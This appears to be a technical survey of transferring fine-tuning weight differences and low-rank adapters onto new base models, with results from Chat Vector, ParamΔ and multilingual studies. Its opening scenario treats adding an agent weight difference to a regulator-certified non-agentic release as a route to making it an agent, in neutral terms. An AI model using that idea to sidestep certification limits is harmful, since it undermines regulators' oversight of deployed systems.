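# Reusing Agentic Fine-Tuning on New Base Models by Transferring Weight Differences and Adapters

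## What a fine-tuning weight difference is and how it is moved

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing AI model to new behaviour by changing the numbers inside it, called weights. Anyone with both versions of the model can subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, save the difference as a file and add it to a different model without further training. Researchers have tried this since at least 2022, first with image classifiers and small text models, later with chat assistants and models that operate software tools.

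Suppose a developer releases version 2 of a model that anyone may download. The model answers questions and drafts text but has not been trained to carry out long tasks by itself, and a regulator has approved it for distribution as a tool without agency (a "certified release"). Someone else has already paid to fine-tune version 1 into an agent. If adding the resulting weight changes to version 2 also makes it an agent, the expensive training has to happen only once, and the same addition can turn every later release into an agent. Whether this works depends a good deal on how much the developer changed the model between versions.

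### Weights, training stages and tool calls

A language model is a neural network made of many layers of small processing units. Each layer passes numbers to the next, and the last layer predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and large models have billions of weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that anyone who downloads the weights can also modify them without restriction.

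The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two stages, pretraining and post-training. During pretraining, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following requests. Post-training covers everything after that, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on worked examples of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, and a reward signal makes the better ones more likely. A developer may also pretrain an existing model further on new text, for instance in another language, which is called continual pretraining.

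Here, "base model" means the model as it was before the fine-tuning under discussion, so a finished chat model can be the base for agent training.

A language model only writes text, so developers teach it to use tools by writing requests, such as to run a command or open a file, in a fixed format that the surrounding software recognises. The software carries out each request and appends the result to the model's input, and the model uses that result to write its next step. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training software-engineering agents, formalises this loop. The state at step t is the prompt plus every tool call and output so far. The model samples an action based on that state, the tool returns an observation, and both are added to the state for step t+1. At the end, a checker assigns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

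Agentic fine-tuning is post-training on loops like this one. *SENTINEL* (2026) contrasts supervised training, in which the model imitates recordings of another agent's work, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the situations its own actions lead to.

Besides its weights, an agent needs tools and surrounding software, which developers call scaffolding. Scaffolding is ordinary code, and moving it to a new model is mostly routine. The weights are the part worth transferring because they contain the skill learned in training.

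### Subtraction and addition

Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. The weight difference is

Δ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

computed weight by weight, so it has as many entries as the model. Researchers also call it a task vector, chat vector, diff vector or parameter delta. The pair of models it comes from is the donor, and the model that receives it is the recipient. The transfer rule is

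θ(new) = θ(recipient) + λΔ

where λ, the scaling coefficient, sets how strongly to apply the change. For a model with just two weights, and λ = 1, the whole procedure looks like this:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Old base | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Old base after fine-tuning | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Weight difference | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| New base | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| New base plus difference | 2.7 | 0.9 |

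A coefficient of 0.5 would instead give 2.45 and 1.0, applying the same training more weakly. A real transfer repeats this addition for billions of weights. The resulting model is the same size as the recipient and costs no more to run.

### Low-rank adapters

A full weight difference takes up as much space as the model itself. Many people who fine-tune open models store something far smaller, a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weight matrix W and trained only an addition to it, which they wrote as the product of two thin matrices:

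W′ = W + BA

A square matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA is the same size as W, so it can be added to W. Together, B and A hold only 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as W (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through the same case). But every column of BA is a mixture of the same 16 columns of B, so the adapter can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions.

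That is enough for many tasks. On a set of language-understanding tests, Hu and colleagues got an average score of 87.2 from an adapter on the small model RoBERTa base, against 86.4 from fine-tuning all its weights. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, they cut the file for one task from 350 GB to 35 MB by using rank 4 and adapting two of the attention matrices in each layer. Reinforcement learning may need even fewer trained weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites work in which adapters of minimal rank match full updates, and *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes a variant that can shrink to a single trained number. These reinforcement learning results may not apply to agents, whose tasks run much longer than a maths problem.

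Agent adapters do exist, though. Bad Theory Labs' *BTL-3*, from 2026, is a rank-32 adapter that specialises Alibaba's 27-billion-weight model Qwen3.6-27B for coding and long tool-use sessions. The adapter file is 934 MB, while the full model is roughly 54 GB at two bytes per weight. In *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, Raschka takes the adapter's benchmark results as a sign that adapters are still a useful technique in 2026.

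Moving an adapter requires no subtraction because BA is already the weight difference for its matrix. Users can merge BA into W and subtract it later to recover the original weights. Bad Theory Labs pins its adapter to one revision of Qwen3.6-27B so that everyone loads the combination it tested. Users could try the adapter on a later model of the same shape, but the lab offers no results for that.

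### From the same base to a changed one

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) made this arithmetic a research subject of its own in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned CLIP, OpenAI's image model, separately on eight classification tasks, including traffic signs, satellite images and handwritten digits, and computed a weight difference for each. Adding two of these differences to the original CLIP produced a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separately fine-tuned models. The best model made by adding all eight kept 91.2%.

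Subtraction also worked. The researchers trained the text model GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, computed the weight difference, and subtracted it from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. As a control, they added a random change of the same size, and the toxic share stayed at 4.8%. The effect therefore came from the particular direction of the change, which might therefore be reusable. The subtraction required no further training, but the researchers had to test values of the scaling coefficient on held-out data to choose one.

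All these experiments applied the difference to the pretrained model it came from or to another model fine-tuned from that same pretrained model. Ilharco and colleagues list this as a limitation. Adding a single difference Δ to the old base with λ = 1 is also trivial, because it just restores the fine-tuned model.

Adding Δ to a base that has itself changed is a further step, and there the algebra guarantees nothing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, took the step early, with models that had gone through continual pretraining in another language. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took it between successive versions of a model, and they spell out the hypothesis behind it. If both versions received the same or similar fine-tuning, the two changes would be roughly equal:

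θ(old, fine-tuned) − θ(old base) ≈ θ(new, fine-tuned) − θ(new base)

In the two-weight example, the bet is that training the new base directly would have taken it somewhere near 2.7 and 0.9.

Transferring a weight change to a new base might fail because its effect depends on the inputs each layer receives from the previous one. For an input x to the layer, the adapter contributes BAx, and x depends on the base. If the developer has retrained the earlier layers, the same BA receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Heirloom* (2026) gives an explanation of this kind for one update of a phone model, where distillation (training the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs) beat reusing the old adapter. A small update leaves most of x much the same, so a transfer could still be useful, but how small the update must be has to be tested.

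### What plain addition requires

Addition pairs weights by position, so every matrix in the difference needs a counterpart of the same shape in the recipient. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls models that meet this condition "homologous". They have the same number of layers, attention heads and dimensions, and the same tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A refresh is a release that keeps the architecture and vocabulary and changes only the weights, so the sum is at least well defined. A generation change alters the layers, dimensions or vocabulary, which makes plain addition across all the weights impossible or meaningless.

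The vocabulary matters because a model's first and last layers hold one row of weights per token. If the new vocabulary has a different size, these layers have different shapes and their weights can't be added directly. A vocabulary of the same size in a different order is worse, because the software applies one token's change to another without raising an error. Huang and colleagues had a size mismatch with Breeze-7B, a version of Mistral-7B with added pretraining in Traditional Chinese. They left out the first and last layers and added the rest of the difference, multiplied by 0.5.

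Two models whose weights have the same shapes can still store features differently. If separate teams trained them from scratch, similar features can sit in differently ordered neurons. Even versions of one model can drift so far apart that they lose linear mode connectivity, meaning that loss (the error that training minimises) no longer stays low along the straight line between them in weight space.

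Computing a full weight difference requires both the donor's base model and its fine-tuned version, but developers often publish only the fine-tuned one. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, a user started a thread about the Qwen3.6 models titled "Base model release", apparently to ask for the missing base. Subtracting the wrong base also causes problems. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released two reasoning models built on Meta's Llama series. According to Cao and colleagues, the smaller one started from the plain Llama 3.1 8B base, while the larger started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been through Meta's post-training. Subtracting a plain base from the larger model would therefore give a difference that combines Meta's chat training with DeepSeek's reasoning training. Adapters avoid both problems because their makers publish the difference itself.

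### How researchers score a transfer

It is standard to compare the transfer result with two baselines. The lower one is the unmodified recipient, which shows whether the addition had any effect. The upper one, called the direct fine-tuning baseline, is the recipient after ordinary training. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025), a paper on adapters for changing base models, treats this baseline as the ideal score. If the unmodified recipient scores 20% on a test, the transfer 50% and direct fine-tuning 60%, the transfer has recovered 30 of the 40 points available from training, or three quarters.

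Papers often report the simpler ratio of transfer to baseline, here 50/60 or 83%. That ratio overstates the method's benefit when the recipient was already good. If the plain recipient scored 48%, the ratio would still be 83%, even though the transfer had added two points. A result is also hard to interpret when the plain recipient's score is missing. Bad Theory Labs reports that BTL-3 gets 88.5% on part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model writes correct tool calls. Its results table has no score for Qwen3.6-27B without the adapter, so readers can't tell how much of the 88.5% came from the adapter.

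For the upper comparison on Llama 3.1, both Lin and colleagues and Cao and colleagues use Meta's own Instruct model. Cao and colleagues suggest that Meta trained this model more thoroughly than the Llama 3 Instruct model from which they took the weight difference. If the transferred model scores lower, the cause may therefore be the older training recipe, a loss during the transfer, or both. Lin and colleagues kept the recipe constant in another test by fine-tuning several checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2 on the same mathematics data and exchanging the weight differences between them.

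For agents, the choice of test matters as much as the choice of baseline. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-weight model in identical situations before and after agentic reinforcement learning and graded its next action. The trained version chose a better action than the original in only 46.8% of situations on a coding task and 42.8% on a grid-navigation game. When the researchers first inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After these inserted mistakes, the trained version also finished the coding task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% before training, and the game 51.3% of the time, against 38.6%. When few turns were allowed, its overall advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed.

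These step-by-step figures come from one small model and two tasks with unusually clear scoring. If they hold more widely, much of what agentic training adds is the ability to recover from errors over many steps, which a test of isolated tool calls would barely measure. A model given a transferred weight difference could then score well on such a test even if it gained the format of tool calls but little of this ability. Detecting the loss would require tasks long enough for the model to make mistakes and correct them.

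## Moving Llama 2's chat training into models adapted to other languages

In 2023 Meta released Llama 2 as a pretrained base model and a chat model that had also gone through post-training. Both worked best in English. A team that wanted a chat model in Traditional Chinese could continue pretraining the base model on Chinese text, but the result would still be a base model. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) describes the same problem with rare programming languages, where models that are further pretrained on a language learn it but can't follow instructions.

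The usual way to close the gap is to repeat the post-training in the new language. The most demanding step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. Each new language needs new human judgements, and training requires holding several large models in memory at once. Huang and colleagues tried to avoid repeating this work by taking the weight changes that Meta's post-training had made in Llama 2 chat and adding them to a Llama 2 already adapted to Chinese.

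### The procedure and the alternatives

The method has three steps:

1. Continue pretraining Llama 2 on text in the new language.
2. Subtract the weights of Llama 2 from those of Llama 2 chat.
3. Add this weight difference to the model from step 1, with a scaling coefficient of 1.

Only the first step involves training. The result is Llama 2 plus two changes:

θ(new) = θ(Llama 2) + (change from Chinese pretraining) + (change from chat training)

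Chat training and language adaptation both start from the same Llama 2 base model, which makes this the easiest kind of transfer to a base that has changed. It should work if the two changes mostly don't interfere with each other.

Huang and colleagues made their main recipient model by training the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, including news, Wikipedia, government reports and academic abstracts. They also built a fine-tuning set of about 80,000 Chinese prompts and answers written by GPT-4. This let them compare four methods: adding the chat weight difference, fine-tuning, doing both, and starting from Llama 2 chat and then doing the Chinese training.

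To measure instruction following, they translated the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark into Chinese and had GPT-4 grade the answers out of 10. For safety, they used Chinese prompts on topics such as insults and crime, plus role-play prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer was safe.

| Recipe (13B, Traditional Chinese) | Vicuna score | Unsafe, insults | Unsafe, crime | Unsafe, role play |
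|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining + weight difference | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% | 23.0% |
| Pretraining, fine-tuning | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% | 46.6% |
| Pretraining, fine-tuning + weight difference | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama 2 chat, pretraining, fine-tuning | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% | 31.3% |

The models and the judge are old, so the scores are now useful only for comparing the recipes. Adding the chat training beat fine-tuning on 80,000 examples without using any of them, and combining the two did better still on the Vicuna questions. In the last row, starting from the chat model and then teaching it Chinese gave a lower Vicuna score than teaching Llama 2 Chinese first and then adding the chat training, probably because the Chinese training weakened some of the chat behaviour.

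The addition didn't always beat fine-tuning. On prompts about physical harm, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, and the model with only the addition did so 5.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues also tested Chinese-LLaMA 13B, which another team had pretrained on Chinese. On the Vicuna questions, fine-tuning that model scored 7.58 and the addition scored 7.07, while combining the two again scored highest, at 7.86.

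Toxicity fell as well. Perspective API, a tool that rates text for toxicity from 0 to 1, gave the Chinese-pretrained model's responses an average of 0.16 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Fine-tuning lowered the average to 0.09, while adding the weight difference lowered it to 0.07.

One of the clearest results is that the addition improved the model's English answers. In a separate experiment with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the model fine-tuned on Chinese scored only 1.64 on the English Vicuna questions, against 7.91 for Llama 2 chat. With the addition, it scored 7.04 in English and 6.58 in Chinese. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge in Traditional Chinese, the addition raised accuracy from 25.9% to 26.9%. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model kept its knowledge, but it had shown little knowledge on this test before the addition, since guessing on four-option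 questions would score 25%.

The only evidence on multi-turn dialogue is one conversation in which the user asks the model to remember the phrase "lightning bolt". The version built from Llama 2 chat by further Chinese training failed to recall it. The version that combined fine-tuning with the weight difference succeeded. The fine-tuning data contained no multi-turn conversations, so the ability presumably came from the weight difference. This is encouraging for agents, which have to retain an instruction over many steps, but a single conversation is weak evidence.

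The method also worked with other donors and languages. Adding the weight differences from two other chat models built on Llama 2, Xwin and Tulu 2, to the same Chinese recipient gave scores of 7.28 and 6.85. A Korean Llama 2 scored 6.08 with the weight difference added and 4.15 with fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues could not compare these results with RLHF done directly in Chinese, because Meta had not published its preference data.

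### Answers in the wrong language

The most serious failure was that some models understood Chinese questions but answered them in English. Chinese-LLaMA with the full weight difference answered only 65.0% of the Vicuna questions and 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese. For the main Traditional Chinese model, the figures were 92.5% and 62.6%. The Korean model answered every Vicuna question in Korean. A likely cause is that Meta did most of its post-training in English, so the weight difference transfers a tendency to answer in English along with the tendency to answer questions.

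This also makes the safety results harder to interpret. Chinese-LLaMA with the addition gave unsafe answers to 2.5% of the insult prompts, but about four in five of its answers across the safety prompts weren't in Chinese, so the low rate may largely reflect Llama 2 chat's refusals in English.

When Huang and colleagues halved the scaling coefficient, wrong-language answers nearly disappeared, with 99.9% of safety answers in Chinese, but the model lost much of the effect of the chat training. Its Vicuna score dropped from 7.07 to 4.61, and unsafe answers to insult prompts rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. When they first fine-tuned the recipient on Chinese instructions and then added half the difference, every answer was in Chinese, the Vicuna score was 7.89 and the unsafe rate was 1.5%. However, this requires some of the instruction training that the method was supposed to replace.

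A newer version of the problem affects reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, pretrained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 784 million tokens, mostly Cantonese and Hong Kong-related text, and then added the weight difference from Alibaba's own post-training. The resulting 8-billion-weight model scored 3.2% above the official Qwen3 8B on a Hong Kong benchmark. But on a maths question they examined, it wrote its working in Simplified Chinese, as the official model did. Simplified Chinese uses one character for two Cantonese words, "only" and the measure word for eggs, and the model mixed them up. Its final answer was still correct, so a benchmark that checks only answers would have missed the problem.

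A larger model with 30 billion weights drifted towards Mandarin phrasing partway through its reasoning. It also scored 1.9 points below its donor, partly because about 4% of its responses on an English test had trouble ending. To get reasoning in Cantonese, Cheng and colleagues eventually used reinforcement learning with a reward that shrinks, to as little as zero, when the model writes in the wrong language or script. This stage alone took 441 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 1,256 for the larger, whereas adding the weight difference had taken none.

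### Later tests of instruction following

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the 2023 answers and listed the lack of human evaluation as a weakness. Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025) included a human evaluation for Basque in *DIPLomA*. They added the weight difference between Meta's Instruct model and its base model to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with continual pretraining on Basque. Native speakers then marked the answers to 100 instructions and 100 harmful requests.

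| Model | Follows instructions | Good Basque | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 15% | 37% | 7% |
| Basque model, fine-tuned on translated instructions | 42% | 76% | 5% |
| Basque model + weight difference | 69% | 79% | 55% |

The middle row is close to a direct fine-tuning baseline, and the transfer beat it by 27 points on instructions and 50 on safety. However, the baseline was trained on 261,000 machine-translated Basque examples with some English mixed in, while the weight difference came from all of Meta's post-training, which a small team couldn't have repeated. That is still the realistic comparison for someone deciding whether to reuse an expensive training run.

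Sarasua and colleagues found a milder form of the 2023 trade-off over the coefficient. Adding the full difference gave the best instruction following, but a coefficient of 0.6 raised the share of answers in good Basque from 79% to 88%. By GPT-4o's grading, the transfer raised Basque instruction following from 20% to 72% in the 8-billion-weight model, but only from 2% to 9% in the 1-billion-weight version.

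Results are more mixed when the comparison is with an official Instruct model that already handles the language. In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) pretrained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models on Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish, then merged each with the matching Instruct model. They tested the merged models on IFEval, which measures whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as including certain keywords. Plain addition on Qwen3 8B scored slightly higher than the official model in all four languages (76.2% against 76.0% in Galician). On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored higher in Basque (50.7% against 40.2%) but much lower in Galician (35.0% against 58.7%). A weighted average of the models, which the researchers used for their main results, lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 11 to 15 points in every language. They found no merging method that was best throughout,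 so each combination has to be tested.

Their reason for merging is close to the question of reuse across releases. Communities with small budgets have to repeat their language training whenever a better Instruct model comes out. Valero and colleagues therefore want to train the base on the language once and merge the result into each new Instruct model. With a coefficient of 1, this is the same sum as before in a different order:

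θ(language) + [θ(Instruct) − θ(base)] = θ(Instruct) + [θ(language) − θ(base)]

People can store and reuse either the chat training or the language training. In both cases, the Instruct model and the language model must come from the same base model.

### Adding reasoning to Japanese models

The same arithmetic can move training that came after the chat stage. In *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025) took their weight difference from s1-32B, a reasoning model. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made s1-32B in *s1* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 hard questions with worked reasoning. Oguchi, Wei and colleagues added the difference to AXCXEPT's *EZO-Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct*, a version of the same Instruct model tuned for Japanese.

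The table shows how many of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, each model solved in English and in Japanese translation.

| Model | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Donor before reasoning training | 4 | 7 |
| s1-32B | 9 | 14 |
| EZO | 4 | 7 |
| EZO + 0.25 × difference | 6 | 8 |
| EZO + 0.5 × difference | 7 | 13 |
| EZO + 0.75 × difference | 10 | 15 |
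| EZO + 1.0 × difference | 10 | 16 |

Scores rise steadily with the coefficient, so the gain is probably not luck. The exact scores are less certain, because Oguchi and colleagues ran each model once and counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that writes pages of working has more chances to mention the right one. This could favour the reasoning models over plain EZO. The best transfers beat s1-32B itself by one problem in Japanese and two in English, but such small margins mean little with single runs and lenient scoring.

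It is also somewhat unclear what the difference contained. Oguchi and colleagues call the model they subtracted "Qwen-32B" and describe it as pretrained, but s1-32B started from the Instruct version. If they subtracted the base model, the difference would also include Alibaba's chat training, which EZO already had.

They did not report a direct fine-tuning baseline, which would have taken little compute. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1-32B in 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours. The same run on EZO would have shown how much of the available gain the addition recovered and whether it was worth doing. The addition saves far more compute when the donor's training was compute-intensive, as with reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

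The Japanese company rinna had already released a model of that kind, *QwQ Bakeneko 32B* (2025). rinna started from a Qwen2.5 32B model with continual pretraining in Japanese, added 0.8 times the weight difference between Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B and the Qwen2.5 base, and then trained the result on 1,300 selected examples. On a Japanese conversation benchmark, the model scored 8.81 for first answers and 8.52 over several turns, against 8.58 and 8.25 for QwQ-32B. rinna gives no score from before the final training, so some of that lead may come from the 1,300 examples.

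### How much the recipients had changed

All these recipients were copies of the donor's own starting model that had been given fairly light further training. The 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese in the 2023 experiment are less than 0.2% of the roughly 2 trillion on which Meta had pretrained Llama 2. Several teams also mixed English into their training text to protect what the model already knew. Sarasua and colleagues tested the effect of this by pretraining one Llama 3.1 on Basque alone and another on 80% Basque and 20% English, then adding the same weight difference to both. In Basque, the two followed instructions about equally well, at 70% and 72%. In English, the language in which Meta had mostly taught the transferred behaviour, the Basque-only model scored 10% and the mixed one 76%.

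A developer preparing its next release has no reason to take such care over someone else's weight difference. The developer may train on far more data, and outsiders often don't know what that data was. None of these experiments used a base model that its own developer had retrained.

The tests also didn't require the models to call tools or respond to their output. The models answered questions, refused requests, translated text and solved maths problems. Sarasua and colleagues note that post-training often includes tool use, so some of these weight differences may have included the effects of that training, but the tests could not show whether those effects survived the transfer.

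## Moving Llama 3's post-training and tool calling to Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 three months later. Each version came in sizes of 8 and 70 billion weights, both as a base model and as a post-trained Instruct model. Cao and colleagues, who work at Meta, subtracted the Llama 3 base from Llama 3 Instruct and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base. Unlike the language-adapted models, this recipient was a new release from the original developer. They also tested whether the result could call tools. They call the method ParamΔ. (Lin and colleagues tried the same step from Llama 3 to 3.1 in a separate study.)

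### The two versions and four ways to combine them

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama 3.1 handles more languages and much longer inputs than Llama 3, and its Instruct model can use tools. The paper marks Llama 3 Instruct, the donor in the main experiment, as having no tool use. The model can still write a function call if the prompt explains how, because it follows instructions.

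Llama 3.1 kept Llama 3's architecture, so this was a refresh and plain addition was possible. The two base models were fairly close on the tests that Cao and colleagues ran. At 8 billion weights, the new base scored 66.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the old one scored 61.6%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they scored 50.0% and 50.3%.

The researchers describe four situations in which a developer could reuse a weight difference:

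1. The developer has a new base model and adds the difference from the last general-purpose Instruct model.
2. The developer has a new base model and adds the difference from a specialised model, such as one for medicine.
3. The developer continues pretraining a base model on private or specialised text, then adds an existing Instruct difference.
4. The developer adds a general difference and a specialised one together, each with its own scaling coefficient.

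They tested the second and fourth cases with Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a medical model that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 3. Across six medical and biology subjects, Llama 3 Instruct averaged 77.5% and the medical model 93.0%. In the second case, adding the medical difference to the Llama 3.1 base gave 89.8%, so most of the specialised knowledge carried over. In the fourth case, they added half of the medical difference and half of the difference from Llama 3.1's post-training. The medical average dropped to 84.1%, but the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 24.4% to 40.8%. None of these experiments tested tool use.

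### What BFCL and API-Bank measure

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of the two tool tests. The model receives a request and descriptions of the functions it may call, and must write the correct call. In an example from *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a user asks for the compound return on an investment over five years. The model must find the compound interest function and pass it the principal, rate and period from the request.

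For much of the scoring, a program parses the model's call into a syntax tree of the function name and its arguments, then compares the tree with the correct answer without running the function. This comparison allows harmless differences in formatting and argument order but penalises a wrong type, such as text where the function expects a number (*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, 2026).

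BFCL has also changed over time. Its third version has 3,951 single-turn cases and 1,000 multi-turn ones, according to *LoopTool* (2025), and the fourth adds tests of web search and memory. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score almost perfectly on one group of single-call tests while failing the multi-turn categories. Cao and colleagues cite the leaderboard's 2024 web page without naming a version and report one overall score, so readers can't tell how much of it, if any, came from multi-turn tasks.

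The second test, *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), uses 73 working tools and 314 conversations containing 753 tool calls. It has three levels. In the first, the model knows which tools are available and must call them correctly. In the second, it must first search for the right tool. In the third, it must also plan a series of calls to meet one complex request. A call counts as correct if it reads or changes the same database entries as the human-written answer and returns the same result.

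Most of API-Bank is short and fairly simple. The conversations average 2.9 turns and 2.4 calls, and only 50 of the 314 belong to the planning level. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) shows an item that requires only one calculator call, for (5+6)*3. Some researchers also make the test easier by giving the model the correct history before each step, so that an early mistake can't spoil later steps. *ToolWeave* (2026) does this. Cao and colleagues don't say whether they did the same or which levels they included.

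High scores on these tests show that a model can call functions, but not that it can work unattended for an hour, notice that a command has failed and try something else. Measuring multi-step tool use, which developers often train by reinforcement learning, requires longer tests like those Zhu and colleagues ran.

### Old skills carried over, new ones missing

The table compares the transferred model with both official Instruct models. It also includes MATH and IFEval, which tests how well a model follows checkable instructions, to show whether tool calling follows the same pattern as other skills. All scores are percentages.

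| Size and test | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3.1 base + Llama 3 difference | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, BFCL | not given | 60.1 | 60.9 | 67.9 |
| 8B, API-Bank | 24.8 | 48.9 | 51.9 | 82.1 |
| 8B, MATH | 11.3 | 27.6 | 28.9 | 49.7 |
| 8B, IFEval | 32.3 | 66.2 | 72.3 | 71.5 |
| 70B, BFCL | not given | 76.8 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| 70B, API-Bank | 13.3 | 85.2 | 82.9 | 90.0 |
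| 70B, MATH | 16.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 66.2 |
| 70B, IFEval | 66.2 | 81.5 | 83.9 | 87.7 |

On both tool tests, the transferred model scored about the same as the old Instruct model. The differences of 0.8 to 3.0 points are probably noise. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives error margins of about 2 points for BFCL and 3 to 5 points for API-Bank, but Cao and colleagues give none for their own results.

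The smaller transferred model gained little of what Meta added in Llama 3.1's post-training. Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B scored 82.1% on API-Bank, 30 points higher than the transferred model. On MATH, the transferred models trailed at both sizes, by 21 and 16 points. The weight difference can't add a skill that the old fine-tuning didn't train, and the new base model evidently didn't make up for the lack.

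Some of the API-Bank gap may also reflect how Meta trained the new model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes teaching Llama 3.1 to use web search, a Python interpreter and the calculation service Wolfram Alpha. Human annotators compared pairs of messages within a tool-using conversation and chose the better one, or edited one if both had major problems. Meta also used several copies of Llama 3 to generate training conversations, including the tools, requests, calls and responses. It based this procedure on the one Li and colleagues had used to make API-Bank's training data, so Llama 3.1 was trained on conversations similar to those in the test.

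The 70-billion-weight results look better for the transfer, mainly because the old Instruct model was already good at these tests. On BFCL, it was only 1.1 points behind its successor, so there was almost no improvement for the transfer to miss. Even that gap is uncertain, because Cao and colleagues give Llama 3.1 Instruct 70B a BFCL score of 77.9% in one table and 75.7% in another, without explaining the difference. With the second number, the transferred model would beat the official one by 2 points. Their medical results contain another apparent mistake, so small differences in this paper deserve little weight. Three of the four scores for MGSM, a multilingual maths test, are identical to those for GSM8K.

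API-Bank is the only tool test with scores for the plain base models. At 70 billion weights, the addition raised the score from 13.3% to 82.9%, closing 91% of the gap to the official Instruct model. At 8 billion, it closed 47% of the gap. These shares probably overstate the knowledge the addition supplied, because a base model can fail a test by answering in the wrong format. On GSM8K, for instance, the Llama 3.1 70B base scored 1.3% in the researchers' tests, while Meta reports 83.7% for the same model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The base model evidently could do the maths, and much of the improvement to 92.3% came from answering in a usable form.

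### Why 95% and 98% sound better than they are

Cao and colleagues report that the transferred 70-billion-weight model reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's performance on average. This matches the twelve benchmarks in their table, where the transferred model averages 75.9% and Llama 3.1 Instruct averages 80.1%. But the old Llama 3 Instruct averages 76.2% on the same tests, so keeping it would have worked just as well. At 8 billion weights, the transferred model averages 59.9%, one point above the old Instruct model and more than six below the new one.

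The transfer can still be useful because it put the old training onto a new base with almost no computing, and the new base may have advantages that the tests missed. The researchers didn't test how well the model handles long inputs, one of the main improvements in Llama 3.1. Long inputs matter for agents because every tool result adds to the text the model has to read. The researchers also suggest starting further post-training from the transferred model, which might reduce the computing needed, but they didn't try it.

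Their other headline figure is a "transfer efficiency" of 98%. To calculate it, they first predict the score of the transferred model from three existing ones:

predicted score = score(new base) + score(old Instruct) − score(old base)

The formula assumes that post-training adds the same number of points to the new base as it added to the old one. In a straight-line fit to more than 500 results at each model size, the measured score rose by about 0.98 points for every predicted point, and the predictions explained over 99% of the variation.

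Individual predictions can be far off, as these results show:

| Size and test | Prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, IFEval | 32.3 + 66.2 − 40.0 = 58.5 | 72.3 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 50.0 + 81.4 − 50.3 = 81.1 | 78.5 |
| 70B, API-Bank | 13.3 + 85.2 − 37.9 = 60.6 | 82.9 |

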